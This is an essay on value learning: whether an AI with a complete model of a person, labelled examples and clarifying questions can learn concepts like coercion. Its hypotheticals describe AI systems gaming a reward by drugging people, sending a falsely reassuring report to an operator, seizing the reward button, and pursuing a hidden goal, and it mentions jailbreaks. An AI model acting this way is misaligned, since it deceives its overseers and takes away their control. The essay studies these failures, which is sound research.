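# Can an AI learn normative concepts from a complete model of a person, with examples and clarifying questions?

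## What the question asks, and what a complete model of a person contains

Value learning means building an AI that learns its goals from evidence about people instead of having a programmer write them by hand. The evidence may be what people do, what they say when asked, or how they label examples. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) gives "value loading" and "value selection" as other names for it, and offers a simple picture in which the AI holds a probability distribution over possible values and updates it as information comes in.

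Such an AI would have to learn many normative concepts, including coercion, fairness, harm and a good life, which people use to evaluate things or say how they ought to be. One way to find out whether an AI could ever learn these concepts from evidence about people is to suppose that the evidence is perfect, so that the AI can predict everything a certain person would say or do. The question is then whether it could learn what coercion is if it also had some labelled examples and could ask her about unclear cases.

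### Why learn a goal instead of writing it

The case for having an AI learn normative concepts is that written goals can go badly wrong. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, imagines a very capable system told to find a process that removes cancer cells from a human body without harming the human. Nothing in that instruction rules out stealing resources or kidnapping people to experiment on. Soares also discusses a real proposal from 2001, in which Bill Hibbard suggested training a simple system to recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language, then building an intelligent system that acts to produce a lot of it. The easiest way to do that is to manufacture huge numbers of animatronic figures that set off the recogniser. If the designer then requires real humans, the system can drug them, and if the designer forbids drugs, it can stimulate the pleasure centres of their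 brains. Each patch rules out one method without changing the system's underlying goal. Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw.

These are thought experiments about systems far more capable than any that existed in 2001, but writing goals down is hard in ordinary engineering too. Abbeel and Ng use driving as their example in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A driver balances several aims at once, and it is hard to state exactly how much of one she gives up for another. Soares compares this to recognising cats in video, where hardly anyone could write the rule but engineers can train a system to recognise them.

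He also warns that a system clever enough to work out what people intended need not act on it. Humans understand why natural selection made sex pleasant, and they still use contraception. Getting an AI to grasp a concept is therefore a separate task from getting it to care about that concept, and the question here is mainly about whether it can grasp the concept.

The closest technical field is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent is given a reward function, a rule that assigns each outcome or action a number for how good it is for the agent, and learns to act so that it scores well. Inverse reinforcement learning instead models another agent's preferences from its observed behaviour, which Arora and Doshi (2018) note in a survey avoids specifying the reward by hand. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) found that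 a large set of reward functions fits the same behaviour, even when the learner knows the agent's entire policy, meaning what it does in every situation. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, still take it as given that nobody can recover the exact reward, and they object that the usual methods assume a person who already acts roughly optimally. A common way to allow for error is to assume that she picks action a with probability proportional to exp(β·R(a)), where R(a) is the reward of a and β measures how reliably she chooses the better option. She chooses at random when β = 0 and almost always picks the best option when β is large.

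### The complete predictive model

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, considered the limiting case of this line of work in an essay on what he named the easy goal inference problem. He gives the AI unlimited computing power and "the complete human policy", a lookup table of what a human would do after any sequence of observations they might make. A complete predictive model is such a table. If h is a sequence of observations, π(h) is what the person does after it, including what she says. If her behaviour is partly random, π(h) is a probability distribution over her possible actions.

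Nobody could write this table out. A hundred yes-or-no observations in a row already make 2^100 different sequences, about 10^30, and a single morning contains far more than a hundred. Christiano calls the set-up a "vast simplification" and uses it on purpose. He expects ordinary progress in AI to produce systems that predict human behaviour fairly well, so he wants to know which difficulties would remain once prediction had stopped being one of them. (His own answer is that working out what the person wants would remain very hard.)

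Rohin Shah's essay *What is ambitious value learning?* uses a similar idealisation, in which the AI can see what a human would do in any simulated environment, however complicated, with false memories of the life that led there. In the comments, Wei Dai objected that someone with different life experiences would be a different person, perhaps with different values. Shah suggested starting with the person as she is today, keeping her real memories, and varying only what happens from now on. This restriction is worth adopting. If h₀ is everything she has observed up to now, the rows that concern her, rather than some other person she might have become, are the ones that begin with h₀.

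Those rows contain her votes, her shopping and her advice to friends, along with her slips of the tongue, the lies she would tell to spare someone's feelings, and what she would say if someone held a gun to her head and asked whether she was acting freely. Each row pairs a history with an action, but no column marks the action as sincere, well informed or wise.

### Coercion as a test case

One example of a normative concept is "this plan coerces people". An AI that draws up plans would need this concept, or something close to it, to avoid coercive plans. Some cases are clear. A plan to get money by threatening passers-by at gunpoint coerces people, while a plan to get it by selling bread at a marked price to customers who can walk past does not.

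Other cases are harder. A plan might change people's minds through psychological manipulation, using only text on a screen. An employer might enrol every new worker in a savings scheme and let them opt out, counting on few to do so. A company might design a product to be habit-forming. Competent speakers of English disagree about these cases, and many would want to hear more before answering.

Two candidate definitions illustrate the difficulty. Under the threat definition, a plan coerces people if it threatens to harm them unless they comply. Under the refusal definition, a plan coerces people if it gets them to do something they would refuse if left alone to think it over. Both are fairly simple and give the right label to the robbery and the bread.

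| Plan | Threat definition | Refusal definition |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery at gunpoint | coercive | coercive |
| Ordinary sale | not coercive | not coercive |
| Manipulation by text alone | not coercive | coercive |
| Default that few people change | not coercive | coercive for those who would have declined |
| Habit-forming product | not coercive | depends on whether they think it over before or after the habit forms |

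When more than one reasonably simple concept fits all the labelled examples, as here, there is an inductive ambiguity. Bringing in a neighbouring concept may only move the ambiguity to that concept. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its Claude models, describes manipulation as an attempt to influence someone's beliefs or actions by illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency. This description captures what seems wrong with the plan that uses text alone. But "illegitimate" is itself a normative word, and a learner unsure about coercion would probably be unsure about legitimacy in the same cases.

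### Actual, considered and correct verdicts

Suppose someone asks whether the savings default coerces the new workers. Three different things could count as the answer.

The *actual verdict* is what the person would say if asked now. Let q be the experience of hearing the plan described and then being asked the question. The actual verdict is π(h₀, q), the table's entry for her life so far followed by q. Getting it takes one lookup, and no one in the debate disputes this.

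The *considered verdict* is what she would say after more information and good reflection. Soares discusses a similar idea, goals of the form "do what I would want, if I had more knowledge and time to think". *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* defines human values as whatever makes people choose one option over another, "suitably corrected by reflection". Rosati (1995) gives the name "Ideal Advisor" accounts to a family of philosophical views, going back to Henry Sidgwick, that explain a person's good through what she would want for herself if she were fully informed.

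In a sense, the table contains her considered verdict many times over, because it includes what she would say after any course of reflection. Let r be one such course, say a month of reading about savings schemes and talking with workers who never noticed the default and economists who defend it. Then π(h₀, r, q) is what she would say at the end. A different course of reflection corresponds to a different row, and the answers may disagree. Shah agrees, in the exchange under his essay, that someone who hears one convincing moral argument and misses another could end up with different life goals than if she had heard only the second. The table does not specify which course of reflection is good.

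Dai proposed letting the person settle that herself. The AI would first learn how she wants her life to go while she works out her values, perhaps in a safe place with time to think and other people to talk to. It would then learn her values only from the lives that met those conditions. Shah replied that this amounts to trusting a very small part of the table. It assumes that anything people do may be a mistake except what they say about how they want their lives to go. Shah thought this better than most such assumptions. Dai answered that he was almost certainly mistaken about how he wants his own life to go. A designer still has to choose which part of the table to trust, though some choices are better than others.

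The *correct verdict* is the right answer about the case, if there is one beyond what anyone would say. Some philosophers think there isn't, and that the considered verdict, properly specified, is all there is to be right about. Others think a person could reflect as well as anyone can and still be wrong about coercion. Even in a sympathetic discussion of Ideal Advisor views, Rosati remarks that they need refinement, because not everything a fully informed person might want herself to want is part of her good. The table has no row labeled "correct", so someone who believes in correct verdicts must argue that some of the rows are good evidence for them.

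The dispute about complete models is therefore about considered and correct verdicts, and what an AI should do with them. Copying her actual verdicts would make an AI call plans coercive exactly when she would, including when she is tired or has misread the description. Christiano observes that a perfectly accurate model leads only to human mimicry. Mimicry may be good enough for the savings scheme, but it is not enough for an AI that makes plans too intricate for her to follow, because her verdict on such a plan may reflect only that she did not understand it.

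### What is left for a question to do

A clarification request is a question the AI asks a person about how a concept applies to an unclear case. When the AI asks about the savings default, the question is one more observation for her. A complete model's table already has a row for her life so far followed by that question, and her reply is the entry in that row, so the AI could have read it before asking. The same is true of follow-up questions, because her first answer and the next question make a longer sequence with its own row, and so on through every interview that anyone could conduct with her. If her behaviour is deterministic, her reply gives no new information to an AI that has the table.

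Suppose the AI has the complete model and is still unsure whether the default is coercive. The model already covers what she would say, so the AI must be unsure about something else, such as which of her answers ought to count. Another answer from her settles that only if someone has already decided that it should. Likewise, if she supplied the labels for the examples, the model already contained them, and the examples can only indicate which of the countless patterns in her behaviour the designers want the AI to pick up.

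Asking questions is still useful whenever the idealisation fails, most plainly when the model is incomplete. *Human in the counterfactual loop* describes a form of supervision designed for imperfect predictors. Before acting on a decision that needs human feedback, the system flips a coin that comes up heads with a small probability, for instance 0.001%. On heads it consults a human overseer. Either way, it predicts what the overseer would say if consulted and acts on the prediction. The rare consultations give the predictor data to learn from and keep the overseer in practice. The essay suggests that no human would need to be present if the predictor were good enough at remote hypotheticals, since the system could predict what Bob would have said if someone had trained him to oversee it. Even with a perfect table, the AI may not know what the person has observed so far, such as what she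 read this morning, and her reply then helps it find which row she is on.

Another reason is the effort involved. Lookups are effortless only by stipulation. A real predictor has to compute her reply, and computing what she would say after a week of thought might take more resources than giving her the week. Asking her can also take more than predicting her reply, because people are slow and their time is expensive. In Anthropic's document, asking more clarifying questions than a simple task needs is a fault in Claude.

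Randomness in her answers matters less than one might expect. If she would call the default coercive six times in ten, the table already contains that figure. Asking her once tells the AI which answer she gives that time, but nothing new about her dispositions. Whether that one answer deserves more weight than the sixty-forty split is a question about authority.

Sometimes, though, her answer is a decision rather than a report. A shop whose model predicts with certainty that she will buy a loaf isn't allowed to take the money from her account and leave the bread on her doorstep. The transaction is a sale only if she actually agrees, even if the shop can predict that she would. Questions that ask for a decision therefore remain necessary however good the model gets. They matter particularly for coercion, because the concept partly concerns whether people had the chance to refuse. Asking is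 also an intervention, because, as Soares points out, any query affects the person who receives it. An AI that asks her a question has moved her to a new row and should expect her later answers to come from that row.

An AI with the table still needs to know where to look. "Does this plan coerce people?", "Would you be content for it to go ahead?" and "Would the people affected complain?" are separate rows and may have conflicting entries. The description of the plan matters as much as the wording of the question. Soares imagines an operator whose friend must go into hiding. The system can take the friend to safety, or it can abandon the friend somewhere dangerous, spend the savings on improving the operator's life, and report that all is well. An operator who trusts the report may prefer the second course. The table correctly records her response to the false report, but that response is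 not her verdict on abandoning her friend. Soares thinks that a sufficiently refined model of humans may already hold the data an AI needs, provided that someone asks it the right question. Researchers have methods for choosing questions, but the table alone does not determine which one to ask. It includes the person's reply to "Which question should I be asking you?", but somebody has to decide whether to trust that reply too.

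## The case that a good model of the person, with examples and questions, is enough

Some researchers think that an AI could learn a concept such as coercion well enough to act on it if it predicted a person well, had some labelled cases, and asked her when it was unsure. On their view, the AI wouldn't need to be told which of her answers are wise. It would use what she says about a case as the label, and be cautious in cases the labels don't cover.

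### The procedure

The steps below draw on proposals by several of these researchers. Suppose the AI has to learn which plans coerce people.

1. The AI learns to predict what the person would say and do.
2. She labels some plans as coercive or not, starting with clear ones such as the robbery and the sale of bread.
3. The AI lists the reasonably simple concepts that give every labelled plan the right label. The threat definition and the refusal definition both get onto the list.
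4. It looks for plans on which the listed concepts disagree, such as manipulation by text alone.
5. It predicts what she would say about such a plan. If it is confident, it treats the prediction as a new label and strikes out the concepts that conflict with it.
6. If it is not confident, it asks her and uses her reply.
7. In the meantime, it carries out a plan only if every concept still on the list calls the plan not coercive.

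Suppose the model gives a 97% chance that she would call manipulation by text coercive. The AI adds that label and drops the threat definition. For the savings default, the model gives only a 60% chance, so the AI asks her. Until she replies, the AI leaves the savings scheme alone, because the scheme is coercive for some workers under the refusal definition. It can keep selling bread in the meantime.

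The rule about waiting gives a conditional guarantee. The AI carries out a plan only if no concept on its list counts the plan as coercive. So if the right concept is on the list, the AI never carries out a plan that is coercive by that concept, even when it has just started learning. The only downside of this caution is that the AI may pass up good plans. The guarantee fails if the right concept was never on the list, or if the AI removed it because of a wrong label, which can happen when a confident prediction is mistaken or when the person herself is. And if the labels are her actual verdicts, the concept that remains is at best the one behind those verdicts.

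The questions in step 6 do real work because most of the people who hold this view have had imperfect models in mind.

### Questioning a model of the person

Soares is mostly a sceptic about value learning, but he gives the procedure some of its best support. He worries about how an AI would search for unclear cases, since any set of examples leaves countless features of the world unmentioned. It might spend its first two weeks asking about wind patterns and differences in elevation, and ask whether happy-looking people need to have brains only after the programmers have lost interest. His concession about refined models of humans matters here because an AI could use such a model to work out that people care more about the brains than the wind. The model would therefore help with choosing the questions as well as answering them.

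Soares sketches a design called "do what I mean", in which the designers identify the part of the AI's world model that represents the operator, write rules for extracting her preferences from it, and let those preferences adjust how the AI rates outcomes. This requires extra machinery, but the AI could potentially cover the whole complexity of human value without anyone coding it by hand or assembling exactly the right training set. Soares thinks this may be enough for a concrete goal, such as curing cancer and then awaiting instructions, but doubts it is enough when the operators don't yet know what they want. He also calls safe extraction "no easy task" and doesn't specify the extraction rules.

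Hibbard's earlier proposal, a happiness recogniser, would have filled the world with animatronic figures. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) argues instead that an AI should learn values statistically from very many judgements, much as translation software improved once engineers stopped relying on linguists' rules. He argues that people can't supply the rules themselves, and cites experiments in which men chose between photographs of two women's faces and researchers sometimes secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected. Many of the men happily explained why they had preferred it.

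His design has two parts. One system only observes. It learns a model of the world, including the people in it, from their conversations with separate assistants that each talk to a single person. A second system acts in the world, and to decide what to do it questions the simulated people inside the model. In slightly simplified notation, the value of a possible future z′ to a person d is

U(d, z′) = [ Σ P(z″ | z′) × w(z″) ] ÷ [ Σ P(z″ | z′) ]

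- z′ is one way things might go up to a certain moment, as the model represents it.
- z″ is a continuation of z′ in which the system asks the simulated d to rate her recent experience and she answers within a reasonable time. Both sums run over all such continuations.
- P(z″ | z′) is the probability that the model gives to that continuation.
- w(z″) is her answer, a number between 0 and 1.

The numerator adds up her possible answers, each weighted by its probability. The denominator corrects for the chance that she gives no useful answer. If the model gives a 50% chance that she says 0.8, a 30% chance that she says 0.6 and a 20% chance that she says nothing useful, the result is (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 + 0.3), or 0.725. Hibbard then averages U over everyone alive when the second system starts up, with parents or guardians answering for small children. Because no answer can exceed 1,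 he compares the average to one person, one vote. He also expects averaging to smooth out inconsistencies in individual answers. It would do that for random errors, but not for mistakes that most people share.

Each continuation z″ amounts to a row of the complete predictive model. The formula doesn't require a theory of which parts of the person's behaviour express values and which are errors. This is a large advantage, since nobody has such a theory. Hibbard also stresses that the designers need not understand how the model produces human behaviour. But the formula takes its values from whatever she would say, so any confusion in her answers affects those values.

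This first version has a flaw that Hibbard points out himself: the system could raise its score by altering people until they rate everything highly. So he lets the person as she is now do the judging. If z₀ is her present state, the value becomes

U(d, z₀, z′) = [ Σ P(z″ | z₀) × w(z″) ] ÷ [ Σ P(z″ | z₀) ]

Here z″ is a continuation of the present in which the simulated d explores an interactive picture of the future z′, with sound, and then rates it. The system no longer gains by changing her later, because her later self doesn't give the rating. It still has to average over the present states that fit its observations and over the futures that a plan might lead to. Exploring the picture first moves her rating some way from an actual verdict towards a considered one. How far depends on the contents of the picture, which the acting system produces. The picture also covers only a short stretch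 of time at the end of z′.

### Approving one step at a time

Christiano's proposal doesn't require anyone to rate whole futures. He expects that working out what a person wants will remain very hard even with a complete table, so he looked for a way to build useful systems that never have to do it. He describes these systems in *Act based agents*, an essay on Arbital, a website largely about AI alignment. An act-based agent follows its user's short-term preferences about what to do next, without ever extracting a final goal from her.

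If the user says "paint all the cars pink", a goal-directed system adopts pink cars as its goal. An act-based agent treats the instruction as evidence about which individual steps she would approve of. She would approve of steps that get cars painted, but reject one that sprays a car while the driver is getting in. The agent can learn both facts by predicting her approval.

In Christiano's account, preferences range from narrow to broad. A chess player may want to castle, keep her bishop, win the game, and live a fulfilling life. The agent attends to the narrow preferences. Christiano admits that he can't say exactly what makes a preference narrow, or which differences along the range matter.

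Christiano argues that such an agent can be safe even if it is wrong about a good deal. It takes only a vague understanding of people to guess that the user would not approve of being killed. He describes a "massive crater" of good-enough behaviour around the right interpretation of her preferences. An agent anywhere in the crater asks her what to do and doesn't manipulate her, and he expects this to lead it to the right interpretation. On this view, an AI with a vague grasp of coercion can still do well if it checks with her about the savings default. But it needs a fair grasp of manipulation from the start, and manipulation is a concept close to coercion, the one it is trying to learn. The width of the crater depends on how rough that grasp can be.

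The drawback is that these agents have "only as much foresight as the user". Arbital lists several ways to make this limit more tolerable. Users can get help from other act-based agents, spend days evaluating a decision that the AI made in seconds, or have people they trust evaluate it. The agent doesn't take an action if nobody can understand how it helps. Christiano intended this arrangement to last at most until society is perhaps ten or a hundred times more capable.

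Christiano made a broader argument in an exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares also worked. Yudkowsky had listed problems that he thought researchers must solve themselves, such as how to stop an AI from causing huge side effects. Christiano wanted to turn almost all of them into ordinary learning problems. For example, a human would reject plans with huge side effects, and the agent would learn to avoid such plans. He argued that this would turn vague philosophical issues into precise technical ones, such as whether a system earns more reward in a given training environment, and that researchers could then test how hard each problem is. Later researchers will have better learning systems, so he thought it made sense to leave them whatever learning can handle and to work now on whatever it can't. He also argued that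 hand-coding has a poor record compared with learning.

This is a strong argument about how to divide the work, but the step from philosophy to engineering depends on a choice that is easy to miss. Once "is this plan coercive?" becomes "does the system earn reward for its judgements about plans?", somebody's verdicts set the reward. The problem is precise because the designers have already chosen whose verdicts count and under what conditions.

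Yudkowsky replied that he feared nobody could test the disagreement before a mistake would be fatal. If simple systems failed in strange ways, Christiano could say that more predictive power would fix them, but even if he were right, the world might end first. If small systems seemed to learn a concept perfectly, Yudkowsky would reply that the test problems were of the same kind as the training problems, while Christiano would expect more capable systems to generalise across larger differences too. Neither result would test the critical assumption, which concerns a far more capable system facing unfamiliar problems. Soares makes the related point that if programmers leave some dimension of value out of the training cases, they will probably leave it out of the tests as well.

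Yudkowsky did not object to trying both approaches in parallel. His argument doesn't show that learning would fail, and applied without limit it would be a reason to discount every favourable result from a weaker system. But it weakens the claim that the question is simply empirical, since the experiments that would settle it may not be safe to run.

### Whether different minds arrive at the same concept

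Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, offered a reason to expect an AI's concepts to agree with ours even in unfamiliar cases, where the trouble may lie. In an online discussion, he described an AI that checks its plans with people. It first assesses how "forceful" a plan is, meaning whether it gives people choices or makes them do things regardless of what they want. If the plan is forceful, the AI consults a sample of people. At any hint of objection, it reviews the plan and consults everyone, and it doesn't force anyone who objects to go through with it. He expected that people would refuse a plan as a precaution if even experts couldn't understand it, and that the AI would accept the refusal.

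Another participant replied that the AI might have many concepts that resemble the distinction between giving someone choices and forcing them. These concepts could classify many examples the same way but differ on a case such as psychological manipulation, so somebody would have to pick out the right one.

Loosemore thought this fear rested on a mistaken idea of what concepts are. He illustrated the fear with an invented language whose speakers use a verb that seems to mean "cook" for rice, bread and tea, but also, in exactly the same sense, for carving initials on a tree. He argued that such a surprise would be possible if a concept were a precise definition with a few strict conditions. In his view, a concept is a large cluster of weak constraints, each linking it loosely to other concepts. For example, manipulation involves intentional deception, which is connected with harm, which is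 connected with unfriendliness. An AI that had learned these connections would count manipulation as forceful even if nobody had remembered to mention that case. Since no single constraint has much influence, he expected minds built this way to tend towards the same concepts despite small differences between them, just as the motion of a few molecules makes no difference to the pressure of a gas.

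Loosemore's opponent granted that this might be true, but had no theory to justify relying on it. Statistical learning theory gives guarantees against some kinds of overfitting, in which a learner fits its examples too closely, but none for unusual new cases. The opponent agreed that the theory is too pessimistic about how people and machines learn, and proposed putting a system through one change of context after another to test whether its concepts hold up each time. Loosemore said that no mathematics shows that such systems have to work as well as they do.

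The comparison with a gas also shows where his argument could fail. Individual molecules have little effect on the gas as a whole because they move mostly independently. If an AI learned most of its constraints from the same narrow body of examples, the errors in those constraints could all be in the same direction, and adding more constraints wouldn't cancel them. Convergence seems most likely for concepts that two minds learn from broad and varied experience. His opponent suspected that it might also depend on how value-laden the concept is, which would make coercion a harder test than cooking.

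### The argument over language models

By 2023, anyone could question a system that had learned from an enormous range of human writing. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that GPT-4, which OpenAI released that spring, should make MIRI's researchers think alignment is easier than they had thought. He distinguished three things: an AI understanding human values, people having a function they can use to judge how good an outcome is, and an AI caring about what that function recommends. Barnett agreed that MIRI had always expected a powerful AI to understand human values, and had always thought it hard to make one care. But he argued that MIRI had also treated getting a usable function as a hard problem, under the name "value identification".

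Understanding alone doesn't supply the function, because an AI that understands might lie or stay silent when asked. GPT-4, however, gives reasonable answers to ethical questions, and it generally does what people intended instead of what they literally said. Barnett contrasted this with two of MIRI's illustrations. In one, by Yudkowsky, someone wishes for his mother to be farther from the centre of a burning building but doesn't specify that he wants her alive and unhurt. In the other, Soares compared a badly specified AI to the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia*, which floods the room after Mickey Mouse sets it to filling a cauldron. Barnett did not expect near-future systems to fail dramatically at filling a cauldron. He concluded that GPT-4 was probably on the way to an adequate solution, meaning one "about as good as humans". He did not say that the problem was completely solved,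 or that GPT-4 cared about human values.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what a human would approve of. He wrote that the stories about wishes concern how much has to get into an AI's preferences, and that getting something into its preferences is a different task from getting it into its predictions. He found little hope in a language model's skill at answering questions about values, because he would not want to put a model of human moral talk in charge of a superintelligence. He would rather give the superintelligence aims such as having a low impact, which he thought everyday human life doesn't teach. Another commenter objected that people write about those aims too, so a language model can learn what they are.

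Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, gave a reason for treating predictions and preferences differently. He argued that reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs, because an AI that reasons badly about human psychology will probably also reason badly about chemistry or economics, but that nothing comparable corrects an AI that reasons well and wants the wrong things. An opponent answered that training can punish bad choices just as it punishes bad predictions. Bensinger replied with the example of an AI trained to maximise diamonds. If it really wants to calculate digits of pi, but believes that making diamonds will help it do that, it behaves as its designers hope, and training has nothing to correct.

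He also compared asking GPT-4 what is good to dialling a random telephone number and asking whoever picks up. Both use short instructions to reach a source of human judgement, and nobody thinks the telephone solves alignment. This comparison seems weaker than his point about diamonds because, as commenters noted, a stranger on the telephone is slow and lacks context, whereas a language model inside the AI could share the AI's information and assess every decision.

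Soares replied that he had predicted language models would find ethical questions no harder than other questions, so their success didn't surprise him. He worried about judgements that people can't easily rate with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. He argued that what a person values about strange and distant futures shows up indirectly in how she reflects and resolves conflicts within herself, and isn't stored as a simple concept like "tree". It is also easy to confuse with related concepts, such as the values people report and those they applaud. Soares expected a bad result if a powerful system pushed the world very hard towards GPT-4's rough concept of what is moral.

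Barnett had anticipated a demand for better than human judgement, and called it unreasonable and out of keeping with the early essays. In one of them, Yudkowsky had written that a finite message would be enough to describe "all the judgments you would make", which sounds like a description of an ordinary person's verdicts. Barnett has a point about the history, but he and Soares were largely talking about different verdicts. Barnett's evidence concerns the actual verdicts people give on cases they understand, and it is good evidence that a system can learn to give those verdicts without anyone writing out the rules. Soares was asking for something closer to considered verdicts, on cases that a powerful optimiser seeks out, and GPT-4's answers to everyday dilemmas are little evidence about those.

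The argument resumed in 2024, after Yudkowsky added a note to his story about the burning building, complaining that people misread it. Barnett replied that with a reliable function, people could replace the hard task of making an AI care about something complex with the easier task of making it care about that function. Yudkowsky answered that a function has to exist physically somewhere. If it is a human pressing a button, an AI that wants high scores may drug the human or seize the button. Barnett was more hopeful that supervisors could stay in control, because judging a plan is usually easier than producing one and supervisors can use other software to help.

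Neither side has moved far since. Soares and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Shortly before, Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that an AI that mostly does what people want during training might not do so at all if it became more capable. Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu titled their critique of the book *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The complaint of unfalsifiability resembles Yudkowsky's own worry that no test would come in time.

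In 2025 the writer J. D. Pressman said that the problem of getting human values into an AI before it becomes superintelligent had "basically been solved". A critic argued that a model has not made its values its own if it can be jailbroken, meaning that someone can get it to abandon its trained behaviour by typing the right words. Pressman conceded that "solved" was probably an overstatement, and said he had meant that people now have a usable description of human values, which they lacked before. A system with such a description may still fail to learn a particular person's values from examples of her choices. *Do LLMs Learn Our Preferences or Just Our Behaviors?* describes a 2025 experiment in which models chose correctly when told which option expressed which value, but otherwise usually followed the writing style of the examples.

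Jailbreaks at least offer a test that can be run before a superintelligence exists. In the discussion of Barnett's essay, Vojta Kovarik, who sided with Yudkowsky, said his view would shift if there were language models that nobody could jailbreak, even without extra filters on their inputs or outputs.

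## The case that complete knowledge of behaviour does not settle what a person values

Hardly anyone in the debate over language models doubts that a system can learn to predict what people say about right and wrong. In Christiano's easy goal inference problem, the AI has a complete table of a person's behaviour and only has to find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation" to what she wants. Christiano thought that researchers had made very little progress even on this problem, and that it would remain hard even if the person made only simple decisions in a toy universe.

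### Why accuracy leads only to imitation

Imitation is enough when an AI only has to match a human expert, and a more accurate model of the expert is then always better. Christiano is concerned with uses of AI that require better decisions than any available expert makes. In those uses, the AI has to follow the person's behaviour in some places and depart from it in others.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. An AI helping her should keep her aim of finishing and correct her estimate of the time. If it concluded instead that she enjoys long nights of writing, it might delete the draft so that she could enjoy writing it again. Both readings can predict the same long nights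 and missed deadline, so the AI can't tell from predictive accuracy which is right. This is why Christiano calls the account of a person's mistakes "the main affair". It determines which parts of her behaviour the AI should keep and which it should throw out.

Researchers' models of human error are very simple, usually little more than random noise. Christiano thinks they are good enough for driving, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. Human decisions come from a mess of interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction, so the most likely principled answer to what the brain is optimising is something like "reproductive success", which isn't the answer anyone wants. He expects that describing how people fall short of rationally pursuing fixed goals would be no easier than describing their behaviour completely. Cognitive science might one day provide that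 description, but he thinks it is more likely to show that the question wasn't well defined.

Christiano can accept all this and still favour act-based agents, which predict a person's approval of each step. Her approval is behaviour, and the table includes it, so a more accurate model of it is a better one, and nobody has to decide which of her approvals were mistakes. The agent can do more than imitate her, because it can propose steps that she would never have thought of but would approve once she saw them. But predicting what she would approve is a different aim from working out what she wants, and when she approves something by mistake, the agent does it.

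### Planners and reward functions

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this difficulty into mathematics. They describe a person by a reward function R, with a value between −1 and 1 for each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all her rationality, biases and mistakes. If π is her policy, then a planner and a reward function are compatible with π when

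p(R) = π

A situation can include everything that has happened to her so far, so π can be the complete table, at least for a person whose behaviour isn't random. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the AI already knows π perfectly, so it has nothing left to learn by watching her. Its remaining task is to split π into a planner and a reward function.

Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The one-line proof uses a planner that outputs the policy whatever reward function it receives. So any reward function is compatible with everything the person would ever do. Three of the compatible pairs of planner and reward function are especially simple.

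- In the indifferent pair, the reward is 0 for everything and the planner outputs π regardless. She wants nothing and behaves as she does anyway.
- In the fully rational pair, the reward is 1 for whatever she in fact does in each situation and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest reward. She always wants to do exactly what she does.
- In the fully anti-rational pair, the reward is −1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the lowest reward. She fails completely, all the time.

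Caution can't guarantee that an AI acting on a person's behalf will serve her values well. The regret of a course of action is the reward it forgoes compared with the best possible course. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the AI does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible for any course of action under any reward function. Since every reward function fits the person's behaviour, the AI can't rule that one out.

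This ambiguity is worse than the one Ng and Russell found. If a person always chose optimally, watching her in enough different environments would identify her reward function except for its scale and an added constant, neither of which affects her preferences. But if her planner is unknown, more environments may not help, because it could depart from optimal choice in all of them.

### Why preferring simpler explanations does not help

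The three pairs look absurd, but they fit the data. Scientists usually handle such hypotheses by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simplicity doesn't work here. They use Kolmogorov complexity, which defines the complexity K of an object as the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it.

Take any compatible pair, including the one that a sensible observer would choose. A program for the pair becomes a program for π with one short addition, an instruction to apply the planner to the reward function. So K(π) is at most slightly more than K(p, R). In the other direction, a program for π becomes a program for the indifferent pair with another short addition, because that pair is just π with a zero attached. The same holds for the other two. Putting the steps together gives

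K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(any compatible pair) + c

where c is the length of the additions. However sensible a pair is, it can't be simpler than the degenerate ones by more than c.

A similar argument applies to opposite values. If a planner p with reward function R produces the person's policy π, then −p with −R also produces π, where −p does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. The two minus signs cancel. Adding them takes almost no extra code, so a preference for simplicity can't separate what the person wants from the exact opposite.

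These results depend on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which the sensible pair has a one-character name. Armstrong and Mindermann prove them for languages in which the additions are short, and note that there is no agreed account of which languages are reasonable. Even a short addition can matter, because the usual way of turning simplicity into probability halves a hypothesis's prior probability for each extra bit. A 20-bit advantage therefore multiplies the prior probability by about a million, and the results don't rule out an advantage of about that size for the sensible pair.

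Armstrong and Mindermann argue, without proving it, that the sensible pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones. A sensible pair has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of someone's mistakes would need numbers like these for all her decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann think that much of this information isn't contained in π, because people judge rationality differently across cultures, within one culture, and even from one occasion to the next. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people a well-known puzzle about gambles and then argued for one of the answers, some of them changed their minds about which answer was rational. People have also thought about rationality for thousands of years without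 finding a simple way to infer values from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these arguments mostly qualitative, since a formal definition of "sensible" would probably already solve the problem. The result about opposites doesn't depend on these arguments, and it shows that simplicity alone can't pick out the sensible pair.

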